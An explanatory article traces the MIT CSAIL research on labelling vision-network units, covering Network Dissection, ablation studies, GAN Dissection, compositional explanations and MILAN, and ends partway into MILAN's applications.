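# Network Dissection to MILAN: how MIT CSAIL researchers labelled the neurons of vision networks

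## How does Network Dissection put a label on a unit?

Network Dissection is a method for labelling individual neurons in an image-recognition network with words such as "tree", "red" or "striped". Researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) introduced it in 2017. They and their collaborators later extended it to networks that generate images (2018), tested whether the labelled neurons matter for a network's output (2020) and built MILAN (2022), which describes neurons in free text. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A network learns its internal rules during training, so reading the program code does not reveal them.

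### Units, layers and the people involved

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of steps called layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the layer's input and computes one number at every position. These numbers form a coarse map of the image, with high values wherever the pattern that the filter responds to occurs. A filter together with its map is a unit (also called a neuron or a channel), and the numbers are its activations. Filters in the first layer work on pixels, while those in later layers work on the maps from the layer before, so later filters can respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

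AlexNet, the network used in most of the experiments below, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. Conv1 has 96 units, each with a map of 55 by 55 positions, and conv5 has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13. A few more layers use the conv5 maps to predict the image's category. Training adjusts all the weights until the predictions match categories supplied by people, but it does not specify what any particular unit should respond to.

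Antonio Torralba, a professor of computer science at MIT, and Aude Oliva, a CSAIL scientist with a background in cognitive science, advised the first projects. Bolei Zhou and David Bau, then doctoral students, led the 2017 work with Aditya Khosla. Bau, a former software engineer at Microsoft and Google, wrote his thesis on the subject under Torralba and now heads the Bau Lab at Northeastern University. Jacob Andreas, Evan Hernandez and Sarah Schwettmann joined later and co-wrote the MILAN paper.

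The method grew out of a finding that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues published in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They compared two networks with the AlexNet design, one trained to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object categories and the other to sort 2.4 million Places photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or street. For each unit, workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk looked at the 60 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked. They named the common theme and struck out the images that did not fit it. After the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different types of lamp, although the network had been trained only with scene labels. It also had more object units than the network trained on objects.

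The number of units per object seems to reflect how useful the object is for telling scenes apart more than how common it is. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in a database of annotated scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object is the most informative clue.

### From activations to a label

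Paying people to look at every unit is slow, and newer networks have thousands of units per layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with Broden, a "broadly and densely labelled" dataset that people had already annotated. Broden merges five existing collections into more than 60,000 images with 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. (The paper's counts per category add up to 1,376; some words may be in more than one category.) Most labels mark individual pixels, while scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

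Network Dissection scores each unit on how well it marks out each concept in Broden, as if the unit had been built for that task. The procedure needs no further training.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of unit $k$'s activations exceed, over all images and positions: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
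3. Enlarge the unit's coarse map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between neighbouring values.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. They form the unit's active region $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ in image $\mathbf{x}$.
5. Compare that region with $L_c(\mathbf{x})$, the pixels that people labelled with concept $c$.

The comparison is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the dataset before the division:

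$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, because an image with no texture labels, for example, provides no evidence for or against labelling a unit with a texture.

Suppose a made-up dataset has three images and the concept is "tree". In the first image, the unit's active region has 300 pixels, the trees have 1,000, and 200 pixels belong to both, so the union is 300 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,100. In the second, the active region has 100 pixels and the trees have 500, with no overlap, so the union is 600. The third has no tree, but the unit marks 200 pixels of hedge, so the overlap is 0 and the union is 200. The IoU is the total overlap divided by the total union, 200 / (1,100 + 600 + 200), or about 0.11. Tree pixels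 the unit misses and other pixels it wrongly marks both lower the IoU.

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If it passes this threshold for several concepts, it gets the label of the highest-scoring one. Bau and colleagues measure how interpretable a layer is by its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten units labelled "tree" count as one.

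The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. If the active region and the concept have equal area and share a fraction $f$ of it, the IoU is $f/(2-f)$, which passes 0.04 once $f$ is above 0.077, or about 8%. A unit can therefore count as a "tree detector" even if its active region lies mostly outside trees. The best train unit in ResNet-152, a large network trained on scenes, scored much higher, at 0.293, which for equal areas means an overlap of 45%. The best house unit in another network, VGG-16, scored only 0.070. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

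At conv5, the 0.5% threshold keeps fewer than one position per image on average, so a unit has no active region in many images. The threshold also caps the scores for colours. Every pixel in Broden carries one of 11 colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. A unit whose entire active region lay inside that colour would score roughly 0.005/0.09, or 0.055, which barely passes. No unit could pass for a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels. The tight threshold was deliberate. In the extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) showed that with a looser threshold, a unit selective for paintings and a unit selective for horses both got the label "brown".

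This procedure measures how closely a unit's activity coincides with a concept. It doesn't show whether the network uses the unit, which the group later tested by ablation (forcing units to zero).

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues had raters check the labels on the scene-trained AlexNet. Raters looked at 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same units earlier. The raters did not know the source of each phrase. The check covered only units for which people had already found a valid description.

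| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At conv5, the automatic labels come within 20 points of the human ones. But 71% of 194 units is about 138, only a little over half the layer. The gap is also much wider for textures than for objects. In the extended version by Zhou and colleagues, the automatic labels score 75% for object units at conv5, against 90% for human labels, but 39% against 96% for texture units. Some mismatches are near misses, such as "chequered" for a unit that people described as "windows". Raters looked only at the strongest responses, so the check doesn't cover what the units do the rest of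 the time.

### What changes the number of detectors

The automatic score made networks easier to compare. In AlexNet, the detectors in conv1 and conv2 are mostly for colours and textures, while those for objects and parts appear mostly at conv5. Bau and colleagues also counted the unique detectors in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on objects, consistent with the 2014 result.

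I don't think the ranking of designs shows that bigger networks have clearer units, because a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues list this among the method's biases, and VGG ranked first when they divided the count by the number of units. *Scale Alone* also suggests that bigger networks don't necessarily have clearer units.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people understand single units and concluded that better task performance does not automatically make units easier to understand.

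The training task affects which concepts a network's units detect. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Their tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles made of image pieces and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. A network trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input never contained colour. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object network on scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units still detected the same concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

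Batch normalisation, a common technique that speeds up training by rescaling activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy on scenes slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but sharply cut the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for training to mix units with one another. They offer this as an intuition, but it fits their main experiment, which mixes units on purpose.

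### The rotation experiment

The activations of 256 units at one position form a point in a space with 256 axes, one for each unit. A weighted mix of units is some other direction in the same space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the axes are not special. They picked random directions, looked up the images that scored highest along each, and judged by eye that these images had as much in common as the top images of single units.

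Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. One is that most directions correspond to meaningful concepts, so a unit has a meaning only because any direction would. The other is that such directions are rare and training aligns them with individual units. Randomly rotating the axes can distinguish between the two. If the first hypothesis is right, the rotated axes will match different concepts but about as many of them, and if the second is right, they will match fewer.

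Suppose one unit responds to trees and another to cars. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one new axis that responds to both trees and cars, and another that measures the difference between them. The rotation loses no information, but neither new axis is a clean tree detector. The researchers applied a rotation $Q$, drawn uniformly at random, to all 256 conv5 units of the scene-trained AlexNet at once, and scored the new axes exactly as before.

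The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. (A figure in Bau's 2021 thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, shows 72 concepts for the units and 18 for a random basis, or 75% fewer.) Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

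Rotating the layer does not reduce what the network can do. Suppose the original network is $g(f(\mathbf{x}))$, where $f$ computes conv5 and $g$ does the rest. The rotated layer outputs $\mathbf{r} = Qf(\mathbf{x})$. If it is followed by $g'(\mathbf{r}) = g(Q^{T}\mathbf{r})$, where $Q^{T}$ undoes the rotation, the network gives the same output as before for every image. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers from scratch on rotated and unrotated features, and reached 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy respectively. So two networks can be equally good at a task even when one has far more units that people can name.

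Szegedy's team probably saw no difference because looking at a handful of top images is a weak test. The extended paper reports that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a rotated axis look just as consistent as those of a real unit, and only the IoU over the whole dataset shows that the match is worse.

In a blog post also titled *Network Dissection*, Bau (2017) wrote that the finding contradicted prevailing wisdom and hinted that networks may break problems down in ways people understand. Bau and colleagues are more careful on the project's web page, where they call the observations "just a hint".

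### Single units against the best directions

Beating random directions shows only that the units are better than an arbitrary choice of axes. It leaves open whether some other choice is better still. There is reason to expect that one is, because conv5 has 256 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so a network that represents most of those concepts has to use combinations of units.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested combinations of units, mainly on an AlexNet trained on objects. For each concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted sum of the thresholded maps marked out the concept as well as possible. They then compared this combination with the best single unit on images that had not been used to fit either one. At conv5, the combination did as well or better for 75.7% of concepts at marking the concept's pixels, and for 88.1% at detecting only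 whether the concept was present. Performance at marking pixels levelled off at about 16 units for objects, about 8 for parts and materials, and 128 for colours.

With enough data and stable training, a combination of units should never do worse than a single unit, because a single unit is just a combination in which all other weights are zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute most of the cases where the combination does lose to concepts with few examples or very small objects. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than whether there is one, and they report a gain of two to four times for networks trained with labels and five to six times for those trained without.

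They also found that the same unit was often the best match for several concepts. One conv5 unit, for example, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In many images, the best single unit for "dog" did not overlap with the dog, often because none of its activations passed the 0.5% threshold. The dataset-wide IoU does not show this because it pools all images into one fraction. Still, for about 82% of concepts at conv5, units with a higher IoU of their own also got significantly more weight in the combination.

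Later work supports the same middle position. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions in convolutional networks that make more intuitive sense than individual neurons. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how well single axes in 12 language models line up with those of other models, with brain recordings and with linguistic features. They also compared the models' own axes with the best rotation an optimiser could find, which the 2017 experiment had not done. The models' own axes beat random ones by a small but consistent margin (between models, an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25) and fell well short of the best rotation. For vision networks, they cite a 2026 study by Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues,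 which also found that the networks' own axes align better across systems than random ones.

Even with better directions, Network Dissection cannot find a concept that is missing from Broden. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, which the dataset has no word for. A unit for the legs of wooden stools has a similar problem, since it covers so little of each chair that its score for "chair" stays low. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% at conv1 to the same gap, because Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the units there. A low IoU therefore doesn't show whether an unlabelled unit responds to nothing people would recognise or to something clear that is missing from the dataset.

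## Do the labelled units cause what the network does?

A unit's activations can closely match the trees in images even if the network does not use the unit to recognise anything. Later layers may give its output almost no weight, or other units may carry the same information. Researchers can't detect either case from IoU, so they ablate units (set their activations to zero) and measure how the network's output changes.

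### The dispute over selective units

Ablation first seemed to show that units with a clear meaning are nothing special. At DeepMind, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by how strongly it favours one of the classes that the network has to tell apart:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

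Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all the other classes. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one.

The researchers then ablated units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error rose on new images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading". *Understanding deep learning through neuron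 deletion*, a blog post by Morcos and Barrett (2018), said that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

The MIT group replied the same year with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They also ablated single units, but recorded the accuracy for each class as well as the average. Removing one conv5 unit that responds to beds lowered the overall accuracy of a scene-trained AlexNet from 50.6% to 50.4%, but its accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses barely affect the average, because a 23-point fall in one of 365 equally common classes lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

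With 365 classes, almost any change is likely to hurt one of them badly, so these worst cases need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, obtained by rotating the layer as in the 2017 experiment, and the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of units had almost no effect.

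The labels give some information about which class the network will recognise less well when a unit is ablated. A simple statistical model used a unit's IoU with each Broden concept to predict the class that would be most affected. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units in two networks that were not used to fit it.

The two teams' measurements are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicts the overall damage from removing it, but found that it predicts the damage in the worst-hit class well. Class selectivity also differs from what Network Dissection measures. In a scene network, a tree detector responds to forests, parks and ski resorts, so it can have a high IoU and a low selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features shared by several classes.

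A network may hold the same information in several units, in which case ablating one of them shows little. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. With the penalty, a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet reached 53.6% accuracy instead of 51.6%, while its mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity was close to zero. So networks don't need class-selective units to classify well. But training with the penalty produces a different network, so these results don't show what an ordinary network does with its selective units.

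How much the labelled units affect what the network does seems to depend on the layer. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed units from a ResNet-50 in order of selectivity and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. Removing selective units first did less damage than random removal in the intermediate layers, but more in the last group of layers. Network Dissection finds most of its object detectors near the end of a classifier, which is also where selective units matter more.

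Ablations in other networks support the class-by-class view. According to *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silencing groups of similarly tuned units, such as those selective for faces, produces recognition deficits that the units' activations predict. In the audio model described in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), ablating 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected particular genres more clearly than ablating random neurons did, and it raised accuracy on country and pop.

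### Which units a scene classifier depends on

The group's largest test on a classifier used a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) labelled the 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer much as before, but used a segmentation network (a model trained to mark which pixels belong to which concept) instead of Broden's human annotations. They then removed units and tested how well the classifier could tell one class from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing scores 50%.

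For "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

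The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on other images, so the loss doesn't come from picking units that looked important by chance. The 20 units also matter for classes other than ski resort. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and complete failure on one class could account for at most 0.27 points of that drop.

Other classes show the same pattern. Removing the 20 units most important to a class lowers accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points.

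These experiments select units by their effect and look at the labels afterwards. To relate the effects to the labels, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which each unit is among the four most important. Units that are important for many classes tend to have a higher IoU than units that are important for one class or none. This helps explain the earlier dispute, because a unit that contributes to many classes is unlikely to score high on an index of selectivity for a single class.

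The labels also make it possible to describe, in words people understand, what an adversarial attack changes inside a network. Such an attack alters an image too slightly for people to notice but makes the network misclassify it. In one example from the 2020 study, an attack made VGG-16 classify a ski resort as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas where the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one. This is weak evidence that the units matter, since any successful attack has to change whatever the class depends on.

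A strong response to a class does not always make the network more likely to predict that class. In VGG-16, the units important to a class are mostly more active when that class is present. But *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, the most active features can inhibit the class they indicate. In the deeper half of the transformer, ablating the activation patterns that best matched a class hurt other classes more than that class.

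### Switching objects on and off in an image generator

Ablating a unit in a classifier changes class scores, but ablating one in an image generator changes a picture, so people can see whether a "tree" unit affects trees. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. Each generator had learned to produce one type of scene, such as churches or conference rooms.

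The generator turns a list of random numbers $\mathbf{z}$ into an image $\mathbf{x}$. The layers up to the one under study compute activations $\mathbf{r} = h(\mathbf{z})$, and the remaining layers turn these into the image, $\mathbf{x} = f(\mathbf{r})$. A unit that matches trees may help to draw them, but it can't be detecting them, because its activations are computed before the image exists.

The first stage resembles Network Dissection. The researchers generate images, mark the objects in them with a segmentation network, and compute the IoU between each unit's active region and each concept. For each pair of unit and concept, they choose the threshold that makes the active region most informative about where the concept appears, whereas Network Dissection kept a fixed share of the activations. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many colours and shapes, with an IoU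 of 0.34.

The second stage changes the activations of a set of units $U$ at positions $P$. Ablation sets them to zero. Insertion sets them to $\mathbf{k}$, the units' average activations at places where the concept appears. All other activations in the layer stay as they were, and the later layers produce a new image, $\mathbf{x}_a$ after ablation or $\mathbf{x}_i$ after insertion. The average causal effect of the units on concept $c$ is

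$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z},P}[s_c(\mathbf{x}_a)]$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the concept and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and positions. To make rare and common concepts comparable, the researchers divide by the share of pixels that the concept normally covers. Suppose that trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, 30% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The effect is then (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 1.25.

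Most objects depend on several units, and a layer with 512 units has more than $10^{35}$ possible sets of 20. Instead of trying sets one by one, the researchers give each unit $u$ a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation $r_u$ by $1 - \alpha_u$, and partial insertion replaces it with $\alpha_u k_u + (1 - \alpha_u) r_u$. The effect now changes smoothly with these numbers, so gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, can improve them step by step. It minimises

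$$-\delta_{\boldsymbol{\alpha} \to c} + \lambda \lVert \boldsymbol{\alpha} \rVert_2$$

The first term favours a large effect, the second favours a small intervention, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search starts from the units' IoU scores and ends by keeping the 20 units with the highest $\alpha_u$.

### What the interventions changed

In the conference-room generator, ablating the 20 units found for people removed most of the people, and ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs shrank or thinned out but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has to include chairs because they define a conference room. Windows in bedrooms were about as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. It may also be that more than 20 units produce these objects. In the dining-room generator, 31 units of one layer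 matched tables or parts of tables.

Bau and colleagues tested the labels more directly in the 2020 study. In a network that generates images of churches, they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, rather than those with the largest effect. Across 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. The label predicted the effect, though nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

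The segmentation network supplies both the labels and the count of tree pixels, so its mistakes can affect both. People did check the labels for one layer of a living-room generator in the 2018 study. They agreed on a description for 201 of the layer's 512 units. The automatic method had a confident label for 154 of these, and for 149 of those, most raters accepted the label.

Inserting an object works only in some places. When the researchers activated 20 door units on a building, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the wall. This worked most easily where there was already a window. The same change in the sky or on a tree had almost no visible effect.

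The group built these interventions into a drawing tool called GANPaint, in which each concept corresponds to 20 units. Painting a concept activates its units at the chosen place, and erasing it sets them to zero. A user can replace a church's steeple with a dome, and the generator produces the pixels. A version called GANpaint Studio lets people edit their own photographs, according to MIT CSAIL's *Teaching AI to create visuals with more common sense*.

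Ablation can also repair faulty images. For *GAN Dissection*, people took about ten minutes to look through the top images of 512 units and pick out 20 associated with visible distortions. The researchers measured the repair by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spread of the features that a standard image network computes from real and generated images. A lower FID means that the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. Ablating the 20 units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units gave 43.17. These figures come from 10,000 images that strongly activate the faulty units, so they don't show how much the generator's output improves overall. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for random ablations.

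### From an effect to an explanation

A unit can affect an object without being necessary for it. In a kitchen generator, the peak activation of unit 314 predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether an image contains a large window. But the network often generates large windows while this unit is inactive, so Bau and colleagues suggest that other units can produce windows too. A small effect from ablating one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit does nothing. The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average value did more damage than setting them to zero.

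We may learn little about how a system works by removing one of its parts, even if the effect is large and specific. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes removing single transistors from a simulated chip running old video games. Some removals stopped only one game because the transistor carried out a simple operation, such as adding numbers, that this game needed and the others did not, so it would be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

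The evidence for the labelled units is better than that, because it comes from two separate measurements. A unit is labelled "snow" because of what activates it, and removing that unit makes the network worse at recognising ski resorts. The two results are consistent, but they do not show how later layers combine snow, mountains and trees into a decision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that, throughout this line of research, what a unit responds to and what it contributes are different questions, and that neither answer alone shows how the computation is organised.

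Bau and colleagues followed the signal from activated door units through the generator. It grew until layer 12, and it affected the final features more near buildings than near trees or sky. They list how the later layers suppress a door in the sky among the questions they could not answer with their method.

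## How does MILAN describe a neuron in ordinary language, and are its descriptions right?

Network Dissection gives each unit a single label from a fixed list, which can't fully describe a unit that responds to several things or to something not on the list. A 2020 method kept the list but combined its labels. MILAN, which came later, writes a short phrase for each unit.

### Combining concepts from a fixed list

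Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined Broden's concepts using AND, OR and NOT. Like a single concept, a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" marks out a region of each image, so they could compute its IoU with a unit's active region. They did this for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

With 1,105 concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all, so the search starts from single concepts. In each round, it extends the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten with the highest IoU, stopping when the formulas contain ten concepts. This method, called beam search, can miss the best formula, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out.

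The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase was almost guaranteed, because the search could always keep a shorter formula, but the formulas can be informative. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the unit responds to sports grounds in general. Its longest formula includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, excludes football fields, and reaches an IoU of 0.17.

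Mu and Andreas also examined 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

A unit that is easy to describe isn't necessarily good for the network. In the scene network, predictions tended to be more accurate when units with a high IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas found the opposite (a correlation of −0.60) in a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The best-fitting formulas in that model described crude shortcuts, such as reacting to particular words.

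The formulas can still use only Broden's labels. One unit got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense only to someone who looks at the images and notices that they all contain vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so a person has to supply that description.

### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN, short for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons", automates that last step. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). It works like an image captioner, except that it writes one caption for a set of image regions.

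1. Find the 15 images that activate the unit most, and mask each image to highlight the regions where the activation is above the unit's 99th percentile. These masked images are the exemplar set $E$.
2. Use a captioning model to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person looking at these regions would write the description $d$.
3. Search for 50 candidate descriptions with a high $p(d \mid E)$.
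4. Use a language model to estimate $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ about any unit at all.
5. Rank the candidates by a score that combines the two probabilities.

The captioning model passes each of the 15 images through a ResNet-101, an existing image classifier, and adds up the features inside the highlighted regions. It takes features from both early and late layers, so the description can draw on colours and textures as well as objects. A second network then generates the description word by word.

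The score needs $p(d)$ because people often write something true but generic. For a unit that responds to text on screens, a person may just write "text". Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much likelier a description becomes once we know the exemplar set:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

A description that people use for many units has a high $p(d)$ and loses points for it. But full PMI also penalises common words such as "the", which leads to clumsy phrases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore give the second term a smaller weight:

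$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

Here is an example with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | PMI | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 | −1.15 |
| "text on screens" | 0.1 | 0.001 | 4.61 | −0.92 |

The captioning model alone would rank "text" first, because it is twice as likely given the images. Both versions of PMI rank "text on screens" first, though the weighted version only narrowly. With a weight of 0.2, a description that is half as likely given the images scores higher only if it is more than 32 times rarer overall ($2^5$), and "text on screens" is 100 times rarer.

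### Training data and agreement with people

Both models learned from MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset the group collected for the purpose. It covers 20,272 units from seven networks. Six are versions of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, each trained once on objects and once on scenes. The seventh is DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Three Mechanical Turk workers described each unit's exemplar set, at 8 cents per description, or about $4,900 in total.

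To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all the networks except one and compared its descriptions of the remaining network's units with descriptions people had written. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts, so a paraphrase can also score well. On the AlexNet trained on objects, MILAN scored 0.38, the captioning model without PMI 0.34, Network Dissection 0.24 and Compositional Explanations 0.01. On the ResNet trained on scenes, PMI added only 0.01 to the captioning model's score.

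The comparison favours MILAN because it learned from the same kind of descriptions it had to match. A logical formula looks nothing like a worker's sentence, so a score of 0.01 is little evidence of whether the formula is right. Workers who described the same unit also disagreed with one another, with average agreement between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on the network. MILAN may score higher than this because it writes short, typical phrases, averaging 2.7 words against 4.5 for people. Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check of the models, not as evidence that MILAN is reliable.

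MILAN also failed in several ways. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes and called some unfamiliar concepts "similar color patterns". Sometimes it described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Its description of a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

### Three uses of the descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues argue that the real test of such a tool is whether it is useful, and they tried three applications.

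The researchers first used MILAN's descriptions to find out which kinds of unit a network depends on. They described every unit in a ResNet-18 trained to classify objects, sorted the units by properties of their descriptions, and ablated them in that order. Accuracy fell faster than with random ablation when they started with units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with units whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "animals, vehicles, and vases". However, units with adjectives in their descriptions are most common in early layers, and units with dissimilar words in late ones, so the comparison with random ablation does not separate the effect of the description from that of the layer.

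The unit for "animals, vehicles, and vases" also pointed to a weakness in the network. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the result as an amphibian. Mu and Andreas had used their formulas to produce similar errors.

The researchers also used MILAN to check whether blurring faces in the training images stops networks from learning to detect them. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes", then inspected the matching units by hand. Across 12 network designs, the versions trained on ordinary images had 213 face units in total, and the versions trained on blurred images had 142, only about a third fewer. Some of the face units in the networks trained on blurred images seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. These totals leave out any face unit that MILAN described in other words.

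The third use was to repair a classifier. The group trained a ResNet-18 on ten object classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. In the test images, the written name was random and usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined.

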